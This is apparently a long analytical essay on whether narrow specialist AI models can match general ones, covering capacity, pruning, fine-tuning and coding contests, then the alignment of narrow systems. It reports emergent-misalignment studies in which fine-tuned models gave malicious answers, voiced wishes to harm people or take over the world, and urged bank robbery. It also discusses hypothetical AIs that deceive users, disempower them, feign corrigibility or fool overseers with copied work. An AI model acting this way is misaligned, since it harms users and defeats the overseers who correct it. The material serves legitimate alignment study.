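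But these figures all measure how many facts, or random strings in place of facts, a model can store, and much of what a useful model has learned is not individual facts. A model that can add does not have to store each sum separately. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random strings, the models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to learn patterns that carried over to new text. One explanation they mention is that a model with no capacity left has to share information between examples. If so, a shortage of capacity can also lead a model to learn more of what different domains have in common, which in the example means a larger S and a smaller T.

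Developers can also keep facts outside the model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) cites RETRO, a DeepMind model with 7.5 billion parameters that looks up passages in a large text database. RETRO matched GPT-3, which is more than 20 times its size, at predicting text. If looking things up reduced T from 5 billion to 1 billion, the general model in the example would need 30 billion parameters and a specialist 21 billion. The general model would then cost only 1.4 times as much to run as the specialist.

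### Competition and sharing between domains

Whether domains compete for room is less clear, because training on one domain can also help with another. Researchers have studied this most closely with languages. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of fixed size on 7 to 100 languages and tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Results improved between 7 and 15 languages, especially for languages with little text of their own, but worsened with every further addition. Average accuracy fell from 71.8 per cent with 7 languages to 67.7 per cent with 100, a decline the researchers named the curse of multilinguality.

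Adding capacity partly reversed the loss from training on more languages. A wider network let a model trained on 30 languages match the one trained on 7, but a still wider one did not fully close the gap for the model trained on 100. The study's largest model had 550 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, put numbers on the effect with 774 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They describe a model's prediction error on each language as

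L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, D the amount of text in that language, and L∞ the error that no amount of training removes. The middle term is the error due to limited size, and the last is the error due to limited data. The two exponents on K show what happens as languages are added. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11, so extra languages do use up capacity, but only mildly. They found ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when it has company.

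A model that covers four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is about a third less text per language. Four separate models would need four times as many parameters. Training takes nearly the same computation either way, about 3.8 times the original amount for the single model and 4 times for the four separate models.

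These results allow a rough guess at S and T. If one group of languages needs N parameters and four equal groups need 1.4N, the shared part is about 6.5 times as large as the part belonging to each group. The law Longpre and colleagues fitted also implies that covering ten times as many languages takes a model about 1.75 times as large, compared with 2.8 times in the worked example. If professional subjects behaved like languages, specialists would save less per question than the example suggests. But subjects may overlap less than languages do. A French and a German newspaper report much the same world in different words, while a tax code and a chemistry textbook have little content in common.

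The effect of mixing languages also varies widely between pairs. Longpre and colleagues trained models half on one language and half on another, and measured how much text each needed to match a model trained on the target language alone. A score of zero means that the mixed model needed twice as much text, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so on average mixing did some harm in these 2-billion-parameter models. Close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, but across all pairs, how much language A helped B was not significantly correlated with how much B helped A. A developer who finds that programming data improves a model's legal reasoning therefore shouldn't assume that legal data will improve its programming.

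Some of the harm attributed to crowding may arise during training, before the model runs out of room. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk, which consisted of biographies of 100 million other people who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The junk took up almost no capacity, but it reduced the useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20 when each useful fact was presented 100 times. With 1,000 presentations, the reduction was a factor of 1.3.

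Adding a marker to the start of every useful passage reduced the twentyfold loss to a factor of two. The marker worked like a web address showing a text's source, and nobody told the model which sources were worth learning. A general model trained on well-labelled data may therefore lose much less from its breadth than a comparison on unlabelled data suggests.

Work on languages has moved in a similar direction. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. In principle, going from 10 languages to 100 takes no more extra space than going from 1 to 10. The paper still found a decline in performance in practice, the size of which depended on the data, computing power and evaluation method. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*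 (2026) cites Foroutan and colleagues, who attribute such declines more to poor-quality text in the smaller languages, made worse by limited capacity, than to the number of languages.

The best result for specialists comes from Blevins and colleagues, who trained separate expert models for different languages and found that they outperformed jointly trained models across 16 languages. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* also summarises this work. Breadth can therefore reduce performance, but the size of the reduction varies with how similar the domains are and how well developers prepare the data, and it was mild in the largest study.

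### Questions that need one domain

The case for specialists also requires that most questions fall within one domain. Its strongest advocates write about agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with other software. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that an agent often uses its model for only a few repetitive jobs, such as turning a request into a command in a fixed format. Developers write long prompts to confine a general model to these jobs, but they could instead fine-tune a small model to do only those jobs. A model trained to use a single format is also less likely to switch to one that the surrounding software can't read.

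The paper estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion, which fits the assumption that running cost is roughly proportional to size. But most of its evidence about ability compares small models with large ones, so it has little bearing on narrow models. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and programming. Phi-2 is itself a general model, though, so its results show that better training can make up for having fewer parameters.

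Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that specialises in calling software tools, is a better example. It beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at that job. But tool calling is one skill with a precise format, and both of those large models are now far behind the best. The paper also records the opposing view that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even one trained from scratch for the task.

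*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default and large ones as a fallback for difficult reasoning, safety-critical judgements and work that draws together very long texts. A company that followed this advice would save money on routine work but would still need a general system for the questions where mistakes matter most.

Specialists can lose their advantage on questions that cross domains. In the worked example, a question that needs three specialists uses 75 billion parameters, more than the general model's 70 billion. The comparison of transport plans needs engineering, finance, landscape and social policy, so it would use at least 100 billion. If every other question needed only one specialist, specialists would still use fewer parameters on average as long as fewer than 60 per cent of questions were like the transport one. A company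 whose customers mostly want code repaired would easily meet that condition, but a city government might not.

The saving also disappears if the specialist is no smaller than the general model. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on law produces a legal specialist that is the same size and costs as much to run. Developers often have good reason to start from a broad model. Longpre and colleagues found that, for eight languages, fine-tuning a multilingual model gave better results than training a model from scratch on the one language until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Many professional fields have less text than that, so their specialists would probably start as general models, and developers would have to shrink them to save anything.

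### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, unlike the model in the worked example, which was assumed to use all of them on every question. Some of its layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks one or a few experts for each token. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses at any one time.

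Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model can still use knowledge spread across many experts when each token uses only a small share of their parameters. They replaced a standard block in each layer of their network with 32 small experts. In a network of width d, each token used 2d² of the 64d² expert parameters in a layer and all 4d² attention parameters, or 8.8 per cent of the total. If capacity depended only on the parameters each token uses, it would have fallen by a factor of about 11 relative to a standard network of the same total size. It fell by a factor of 1.3 when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and by 1.5 with 100 presentations.

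A mixture-of-experts version of the general model in the example could hold 70 billion parameters and use about 25 billion per token, the same as a specialist. If the whole model had to be 1.3 times larger to make up for lost capacity, it would hold 91 billion and use about 33 billion. It would use somewhat more compute per question than a specialist but need little more than a third of the memory of ten specialists. A single system can therefore achieve most of the largest saving claimed for separate systems.

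Judged by its abilities, a mixture-of-experts model is one general system. The word "expert" is misleading because the router selects experts separately for each token, and nothing in ordinary training makes an expert correspond to a subject such as law. A developer therefore usually can't extract the part that handles law and sell it separately.

Developers can also get the same saving with separate specialists if they keep one copy of the shared parameters and train a small add-on for each domain, which they load when a question needs it. In the example, they would store 70 billion parameters and run 25 billion at a time. Each combination of base and add-on would count as a specialist, although all ten would share most of their parameters. Capacity alone therefore gives developers little reason to prefer ten such specialists to a single model with a router.

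Some reasons for separate systems remain. A whole mixture-of-experts model has to fit in memory, so a phone or a small clinic with room for 25 billion parameters could run the medical specialist but not the general model. Allen-Zhu and Li also note that mixture-of-experts models usually perform worse than dense models with the same total number of parameters. Since they store knowledge nearly as well, their weakness must lie elsewhere, and it might affect domains that depend on difficult reasoning more than those that depend on recall.

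### Subquestions that no user asks

Iterated amplification uses model capacity that ordinary training does not, because the model must also learn to answer the human's subquestions. In the transport example, these include how to correct current passenger figures for measurement error and what passengers would pay to get from the last stop to their destination. Few users would ask a transport assistant these questions. But Christiano and colleagues warn that the range of training questions determines how the model allocates its capacity, so each such subquestion leaves less capacity for the questions people care about.

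Specialists need more extra capacity for this than a general model does. A general model already covers finance and landscape for its own users, so it only has to make room for subquestions that are unusual within each field. A specialist also has to make room for parts of other fields. Suppose each specialist in the example needs a fifth of the knowledge in each of the other nine domains. That adds 9 billion parameters, bringing each specialist to 34 billion. Each would still be cheaper to run than the general model, but by a factor of 2.1 instead of 2.8, and the full set would take almost five times as much storage as the general model. Each would also be 36 per cent larger than a specialist trained without alignment measures, and so less competitive in Christiano's sense.

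Developers could keep most of the extra parameters out of the finished product by training a smaller specialist only on the broader model's answers to users' questions. The subquestions would then take up capacity only during training. Specialists that consulted one another would also each avoid the extra 9 billion parameters, but each training question would occupy several models at once. In a mixture-of-experts model, parameters that mainly serve subquestions would take up memory but add little to the computation needed to run it.

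Rare subquestions pose a further difficulty. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) studies models trained on a small set of fact-rich text mixed into a much larger body of web pages. A model with limited capacity reduces its error most by learning whatever gives the largest improvement for the capacity it uses. When the fact-rich text is below a certain share of the mixture, a small model gains more by using its capacity on the web pages, and it may learn almost nothing from the fact-rich text. This threshold depends on the size of the model.

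A subquestion about municipal borrowing could make up too small a share of the training questions for a small transport specialist model to learn it, even though answers to many larger questions depend on it. Developers could raise that share until the model learned it, but that would leave a smaller share for the questions that users ask.

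## How strong narrow systems can be made

A model can have ample capacity for a skill and still never learn it. Bits-per-parameter figures describe how much a trained network can store, but a developer who wants a strong specialist also needs a way to train the skill into it. The developer can train a model only on data from one domain, cut down a general model, or train a general model further on the chosen domain. Only the first option requires no general model, and it is also the one where failure to learn is most likely to be the obstacle.

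### Training on narrow data alone

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show how that obstacle can arise. The task is to compute parity, meaning whether a set of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Each input consists of some control bits followed by some task bits, and each control bit has its own fixed set of positions among the task bits. If only one control bit is on, the example is atomic, and the network has to give the parity of the bits in that control bit's set. If several are on, the example is composite, and the network has to give the parity of all their sets taken together.

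Suppose control bit A covers three positions that hold 1, 0 and 1, and control bit B covers three others that hold 1, 0 and 0. The answer is even when only A is on and odd when only B is on. When both are on, the six positions contain three ones, so the answer is odd. A network that can already do the two atomic tasks can get the composite answer by combining their results.

In the main experiment, each of four control bits corresponded to an atomic task that depended on four of the 64 task bits. The composite task, with all four control bits on, depended on 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal shares of the four atomic tasks and the composite one. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 had learned the composite task, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on composite examples alone, and none learned the task within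 two billion examples.

The task is hard to learn from composite examples alone because they give a network nothing to learn gradually. The networks were large enough, since others of the same size had learned the task from the mixture. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, and a network that has found 15 of the right ones still predicts the answer no better than chance. There are only about 635,000 ways to choose four positions. Michaud and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the mixture work out the four small parities in their first layer and combine them in the second. Networks with a single hidden layer succeeded in 19 runs out of 40 and learned much more slowly. But they did better than the networks trained on composite examples alone, so breadth must also help in some way this explanation doesn't cover.

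The permutation problem in the 2018 amplification experiments has a similar structure, since X must learn the case k = 22 before it can learn k = 45. In both cases, the simpler skills belong to the same field as the harder one. The parity result is therefore good evidence that a specialist has to learn the foundations of its own subject, but it doesn't show that a programming model needs to know Roman history. Such a model might need arithmetic, logic and ordinary English, and developers can't learn from an artificial task how far those foundations extend.

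Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and leave open whether real tasks show effects this strong. They also point out that narrow training works in many domains. A self-driving car, for instance, does not need to learn from a large body of text. AlphaGo Zero learned from Go alone, and self-play made the early stages easy because its opponent was always about its own strength. A field such as law has no comparable way to produce simple cases first and harder ones later.

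### Shrinking a general model

If a skill takes broad training to learn, a developer can train a general model first and extract the skill afterwards. The developer can distil the large model into a small new network, or prune the large network by deleting parts of it and then training the remainder further.

Pruning a network, or deleting some of its neurons, would be an easy way to remove unwanted skills if each skill had its own neurons. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks and tried to keep one while removing the other. They switched off each neuron to measure how much the error on the wanted task changed, then deleted the neurons that changed it least. Performance fell quickly. A little more training restored the wanted skill, but it could often restore part of the unwanted one too. How entangled the two skills were depended on the network's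 random initialization, and in some networks they separated cleanly.

A penalty during further training made the skills easier to separate. The method, called group lasso, adds to the usual error a multiple of

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

where each group g contains the weights into and out of one neuron. Training can reduce R by bringing all the weights of a little-used neuron to zero, which concentrates the wanted skill in fewer neurons. After 10,000 steps of this training on the wanted task, the researchers could delete more of the network without losing that skill. They could no longer recover the unwanted skill, however many or few neurons they had deleted.

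The next experiments used natural data. For handwritten digits, the narrow task was to recognise even digits only, and the starting network had 2,400 hidden neurons. Each method had to produce a smaller network that was 97 per cent accurate. At a given size, pruning needed fewer training examples than either distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning could reliably reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

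For language models, the narrow task was to predict the next token in files of Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python. For comparison, they trained new networks, some on Python files alone and others to match the predictions of the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Pruning needed much less data to reach the same error with a network of the same size.

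The comparison leaves out the large amount of computation used to train the original Llama. The pruned network benefits from that training, while the new networks started from random weights. The researchers therefore state their conclusion for a developer who already has a general model. Making another specialist by pruning takes little computation, but someone still has to train the general model first.

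They also found that, after moderate retraining, deleting parts of the Llama model at random worked about as well as choosing which parts to delete. If the model's skill at Python were confined to certain neurons, random deletion would have destroyed many that a careful choice would have spared. The skill is probably spread across the network, in which case retraining restores much of it.

The researchers used a simple pruning procedure and did not tune the training settings for each size of language model, so all the methods might do better than they did here. They measured how well the models predicted Python text, but did not ask them to write working programs or test the pruned models on anything else. The small Python model may have kept much of its knowledge of cooking, as some parity networks kept the skill that the researchers had tried to delete. The experiment therefore produced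 smaller models that do well in one domain, but it did not establish how narrow they are.

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes a model generally capable. If it has learned many separate circuits, each suited to a particular task, developers should be able to transfer the circuits they want into a small and equally competent specialist. If it instead applies a single algorithm to everything, a strong specialist would need the whole algorithm, and leaving out other subjects would save little. In the storage arithmetic, almost everything the model needs would then belong to the shared part S. Their pruning results don't settle the question, because circuits with separate functions may still be spread across the same neurons.

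### Fine-tuning a general model

Most developers of specialised AI systems now start with a base model and train it further. Eric Drexler's 2019 report on AI services, which described advanced AI as a large collection of separate systems, came out before this was common. A later criticism is that he overlooked base models and so misjudged the resources needed to build specialised systems.

A simple calculation illustrates the criticism. Training n specialists from scratch, at C each, costs nC. Buying or training a base model for B and adapting it to each specialty for c costs B + nc. With invented figures of 1 billion dollars for C, 5 billion for B and 10 million for c, 200 specialists cost 200 billion dollars to train from scratch but 7 billion to adapt from a base model, including the base model itself. At these prices, the base model is cheaper for six or more specialists.

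On these figures, each further specialist costs a hundredth as much as one trained from scratch. Businesses could then automate many kinds of work soon after a good base model appears, instead of waiting for a separate large investment in each. The few companies that can afford to train base models would supply the starting point for nearly everyone else's specialists. Specialists would still be worth making where a much smaller model is good enough, as it may be for translation but not for helping to run a company.

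Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe this route in detail in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They started with two general models from Nvidia. The smaller, Nemotron-3-Nano, has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. It earned 21.7 per cent of the points in single attempts at the problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils.

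Three passes of training on 1.2 million worked solutions to programming problems raised the model's score to 46.7 per cent. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each program that passed all its tests, then added less than two points. With reinforcement learning alone, the model reached only 24.9 per cent after 30 steps. A general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the worked solutions, so this specialist depended on general models for both its starting point and the solutions it was trained on.

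A better starting point also mattered more than longer training. The larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, was trained on fewer than half a million worked solutions in a single pass, with no further reinforcement learning on code. It scored 50.7 per cent, slightly higher than the small specialist scored after far more training.

### Changes in conduct outside the domain

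A model fine-tuned on car maintenance can still answer questions about money and politics, but its answers may have changed in ways that have nothing to do with cars.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate of misaligned answers was about 20 per cent on eight questions selected afterwards because they gave interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

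Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice as well as bad code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately and tested each resulting model on 44 prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

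Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. The effect appeared when a quarter of the training answers were wrong in health, but it took three-quarters in code. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model.

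Wang and colleagues then looked inside the models and found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o, which they called the toxic persona, that is strongest when the text quotes morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. They propose that a model learns many kinds of character from its first, broad training, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers, along with the rest of that character's behaviour. If they are right, the side effect depends on the breadth of the base model, and a system trained only on code might have no such character to strengthen.

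How often this happens is less certain. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned its task. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill.

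The apparent threshold at 200 billion parameters may be specific to code. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time.

The effect also depends on the form of the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each of 822 test prompts lay to the fine-tuning data in the base model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers, and the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Recasting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by about half on average.

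*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but artificial questions and answers made from the same documents did. This matters because developers increasingly fine-tune specialist models on text written by other models.

Researchers disagree about how easily further training repairs the damage. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 short steps, only 0.5 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an equally rapid recovery in a smaller model, but then noticed that their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could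 misalign the repaired model again. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a small batch of good examples at the end of training will undo the effects of earlier training.

These experiments used deliberately bad data, and the models trained on correct answers behaved well. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on sound medical records has much less to fear than one whose records contain many errors. But even the hospital with sound records would have to test the model on more than medicine to find out whether anything had gone wrong.

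### Specialists and general models on the same tasks

Programming contests allow a fairly direct comparison of narrow and general systems, because everyone faces the same problems and a program either passes its tests or fails. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, compared o1, a general model, with o1-ioi, a version given extra reinforcement learning on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The specialized model also used a hand-designed procedure to generate thousands of programs and choose which to submit.

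On Codeforces, a site that rates competitive programmers, o1 reached a rating of 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. The later general model o3, which had much more reinforcement learning and no hand-designed procedure for contests, reached 2724. On the 2024 olympiad problems, with a limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 and o3 scored 395.64, above the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal.

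El-Kishky and colleagues observed that o3 had learned part of the specialist's procedure without instruction. For some problems, it wrote a slow but simple program and used it to check the answers of a faster one. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation, because o3 was newer and had more training, and they did not test a specialised version of it. The specialist had clearly outperformed the general model they built it from, but it lost its lead when a better general model arrived.

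Ficek and colleagues provide a more recent comparison. The table shows the share of points several models earned in single attempts at the 2025 olympiad problems.

| Model | Type | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | General | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano after specialisation | Specialist | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | General | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Specialist | 50.7% |
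| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 55.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, taught by GLM-5.2 | Specialist | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% |

Specialisation helped both Nvidia models. The small specialist beat the larger model before specialisation, although the larger model uses about 18 times as many parameters for each token. But in this test each specialist scored lower than the general model that had taught it. On LiveCodeBench Pro, another set of contest problems, the small specialist beat its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 71.6 per cent to 69.5 per cent.

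The large specialist then outscored every human at the 2026 olympiad, with 535.4 points out of 600 against the best human's 498.27. Ficek and colleagues ran it during the contest under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but unofficially and without supervision by the organisers. In each of five rounds, the system generated at least 200 programs per problem, submitted ten varied ones and used the scores to guide the next round. It ran on up to 760 processors.

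Much of that success came from the search. To generate programs fast enough, the researchers stored the model's parameters at lower precision, which cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4 to 52.8 per cent. The winning model was therefore further behind GLM-5.2 on single attempts than the version in the table. The 2026 olympiad results include no general model with the same search procedure, so the victory is evidence for a well-designed system built around a specialist, but it doesn't show whether a general model in the same system would have scored higher.

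The case for specialists looks better in some other fields. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) cites chess programs, which play far better than any human, and AlphaFold, which was designed only to predict the shapes of proteins and did so much more accurately than earlier methods. But the paper's source for AlphaFold dates from 2021, and the paper does not compare it with a recent general model. The example therefore shows that a specialist can take the lead in a science, but not whether specialists stay ahead as general models improve.

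Goldfeder and colleagues mainly extend the argument about model capacity to computation. They argue that a system that spends all its computation on one task should outperform one that spreads the same amount over many. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem has less force for the problems people want solved, because these are a small, related subset of all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that training on related tasks can help with each of them, and that a general system might match a specialist by routing tasks internally.

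Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to build something less narrow than their paper's title suggests. They propose judging AI by how quickly it learns new skills, and they expect it to acquire generic knowledge by finding structure in unlabelled data, and then specialise. A developer who followed this advice would still start with a broad system and produce the specialists from it.

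## Whether a narrow system can be aligned with its user

A narrow system in a programming contest only has to write a program that passes the tests, so it doesn't need information about who wants the program or why. Intent alignment requires more, because a system that tries to do what its user wants must have learned something about the user as well as its subject.

### A model of the user

Nguyen's example is an AI painting a wall for someone who wants it blue. If the AI is intent aligned, it aims to paint the wall whatever colour the user wants, and painting it blue is only a means to that. An AI whose final aim is a blue wall would usually do the same work, but it would have no reason to stop if the user decided on green instead, or if the office had recorded the order wrongly.

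A system with the first aim needs some model of the user, though it can be a small one. The painter has to represent that someone has a preference, that the order form is evidence of it, and that this evidence may be wrong. It also has to judge when to ask the user. Christiano thinks an aligned assistant should weigh how much the decision matters to the user, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

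The painter should ask the user whenever qR is greater than c, where q is the chance that its best guess is wrong, R is the cost of a mistake to the user in pounds, and c is the annoyance of an interruption, also valued in pounds. If there is a 5 per cent chance of the wrong blue, repainting costs £600 and the user would put the annoyance at £2, the painter should ask, because the expected cost of guessing is £30. It shouldn't ask about the shade of the undercoat, which nobody will see. Both R and c depend on the user, so a system that had learned only about paint couldn't estimate either.

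Christiano allows that it may not be meaningful to talk about alignment for very weak systems, such as an assistant that can't recognise or communicate with its user. AlphaGo Zero seems to be such a system, since it represents positions and moves but not the person who wants to win. A machine that sprays whichever colour someone enters a code for is another.

These cases suggest an argument against the idea of an aligned specialist. A system can't try to do what its user wants unless it represents what the user wants, and a specialist trained purely on its subject doesn't. If such a specialist is safe, it is only because its task is bounded. The spraying machine stops at the edge of the wall and can't order more paint. If its owner put it in charge of a building's appearance for twenty years, it might paint over the windows because glass is harder to keep clean than paint.

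The argument holds for the spraying machine but not for every specialist, because a limited job requires only limited knowledge of the user. A question on the Alignment Forum, *What term do people use for the definition of alignment...*, gives the example of an employer who cares a great deal that their parents are well looked after but doesn't intend an employee to look after them. An employee who sticks to the job is doing what the employer wants. Similarly, a painting specialist can be intent aligned without knowing most of what its user cares about, as long as it knows what the user wants from a painter.

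### Narrow and ambitious value learning

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, Christiano discusses how much of a user's values a system has to learn. At the ambitious extreme, an AI learns its user's preferences about very long-term outcomes. If the user died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing the user's goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. At the narrow extreme, it learns the user's smaller, immediate goals, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct what the user would recognise as errors, but it doesn't replace the user's short-term goals with very different ones of its own.

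The ambitious version is hard because people are uncertain and inconsistent about many of the things a system would have to learn, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. Christiano doubts there is a single fact about "what I want" in many of these cases. He considers the narrow version relatively tractable, and it seems to be all the painting job needs.

He also states the main objection to it. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use such plans. A system that only helps with the next small goal seems to leave that ability unused. Christiano gives three reasons to think the narrow approach goes further than this suggests:

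- Some short-term goals are very general. People want to understand the world better, gain resources and stay in effective control of their AI systems, and an AI could pursue these goals with all its ingenuity while leaving the results in human hands.
- An AI that understands someone's immediate aims could help that person deliberate with fewer mistakes, and the conclusions could then guide larger decisions.
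- People with capable assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves, even if each assistant only helps with short-term goals.

"Narrow" here describes the preferences that the AI learns, not its range of subjects. A general system could learn narrow preferences in a hundred fields. Christiano's first reason requires a system with broad abilities, since gaining resources while keeping them under meaningful human control involves business, law, security and much else. His third reason suits specialist systems better. A person could use separate AI systems for painting, law and accounting, each of which has learned its user's preferences in that field, and do the long-term planning alone. This works only while people can plan well enough to combine what the specialists offer.

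In *What is narrow value learning?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses the same term somewhat differently. He applies it to any method that produces the behaviour people want in some narrow domain, without expecting that behaviour to carry over to new situations. The simplest such method is imitation, so a robot that copies skilled painters would count even if it had learned nothing about why they put down dust sheets. It would behave well on ordinary jobs, but on an unusual one, such as a room full of musical instruments, it might not protect what the user would want protected. A robot that fit Christiano's definition would have learned what the dust sheets are for.

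### Corrigibility

A system that only partly understands its user will sometimes be wrong, so it matters whether the user can correct it. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano calls an AI corrigible if, among other things, it helps its users find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, clarify their preferences and remain in control of their resources. Other writers had often used the word for particular behaviours, such as respecting an off-switch.

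An AI can be intent-aligned without being corrigible. Christiano imagines one that effectively optimises its user's long-term values but disempowers the user in the short term so that it can expand faster. He prefers systems that follow the user's short-term preferences, meaning what the user would endorse at the time. Users normally want a machine to stop when they press the off button, so such a system stops without a special mechanism.

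Christiano doesn't think this takes a very accurate model of the user. Suppose an AI chooses actions by predicting how happy its user would be with each one. If it is considering an action because it would deceive the user, it shouldn't have trouble predicting that the user will object. He argues that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing a plan that would. If so, a narrow system capable of serious deception would already understand people well enough to know that they don't want to be deceived.

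But users can lose control without any deception. A specialist system that runs a city's water pumps might find a more efficient schedule that is too intricate for any engineer to take over by hand. Even if the system always shut down when told to, the city could not safely turn it off. To avoid this, the system would have to know about more than pumps, including what engineers can follow, how long the city can go without water, and that people would mind being so dependent on it.

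A rule against irreversible actions would be a simpler safeguard, but it has the same difficulty. Wei Dai, who has criticised many of Christiano's ideas, argues that whether an action counts as reversible depends on what people value. The pumps could drain a pond and refill it to its old level. Someone who cares only about the water would call that reversible, but someone who cares about the frogs that lived there would not.

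Christiano also argues that corrigibility tends to strengthen itself. An agent that is slightly wrong about its user's preferences still knows that the user would want the error fixed, so it will help fix it and try to build successors that serve the user better. On this view, small initial errors don't matter much. A pump controller that can't inspect or design AI systems can't help in these ways. Its engineers can correct it, but they have to find the errors themselves.

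Yudkowsky worries that an AI may seem corrigible while it is weaker than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano disagrees because he expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle it looks up and reinterprets. He grants that learned corrigibility could fail on unfamiliar inputs. Yudkowsky's worry applies less to a specialist system whose developers never make it more intelligent, since they can test it at the level of ability it will have in use.

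### Informed oversight

In iterated amplification, corrigible behaviour has to come from an overseer that rewards it. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why this can be difficult even when the overseer is more intelligent than the model. An overseer B wants a weaker agent A to do as well as possible by some measure of value, U. A produces an output y, and B gives it a reward B(y). If that reward is as good an estimate of U(y) as A could make, A can do no better than to aim at what B really values. But A may know something about its output that B doesn't, even if B knows more about nearly everything else. For example, an AI asked for an original story could copy one from an obscure book, and an overseer that didn't know the book would reward it for originality.

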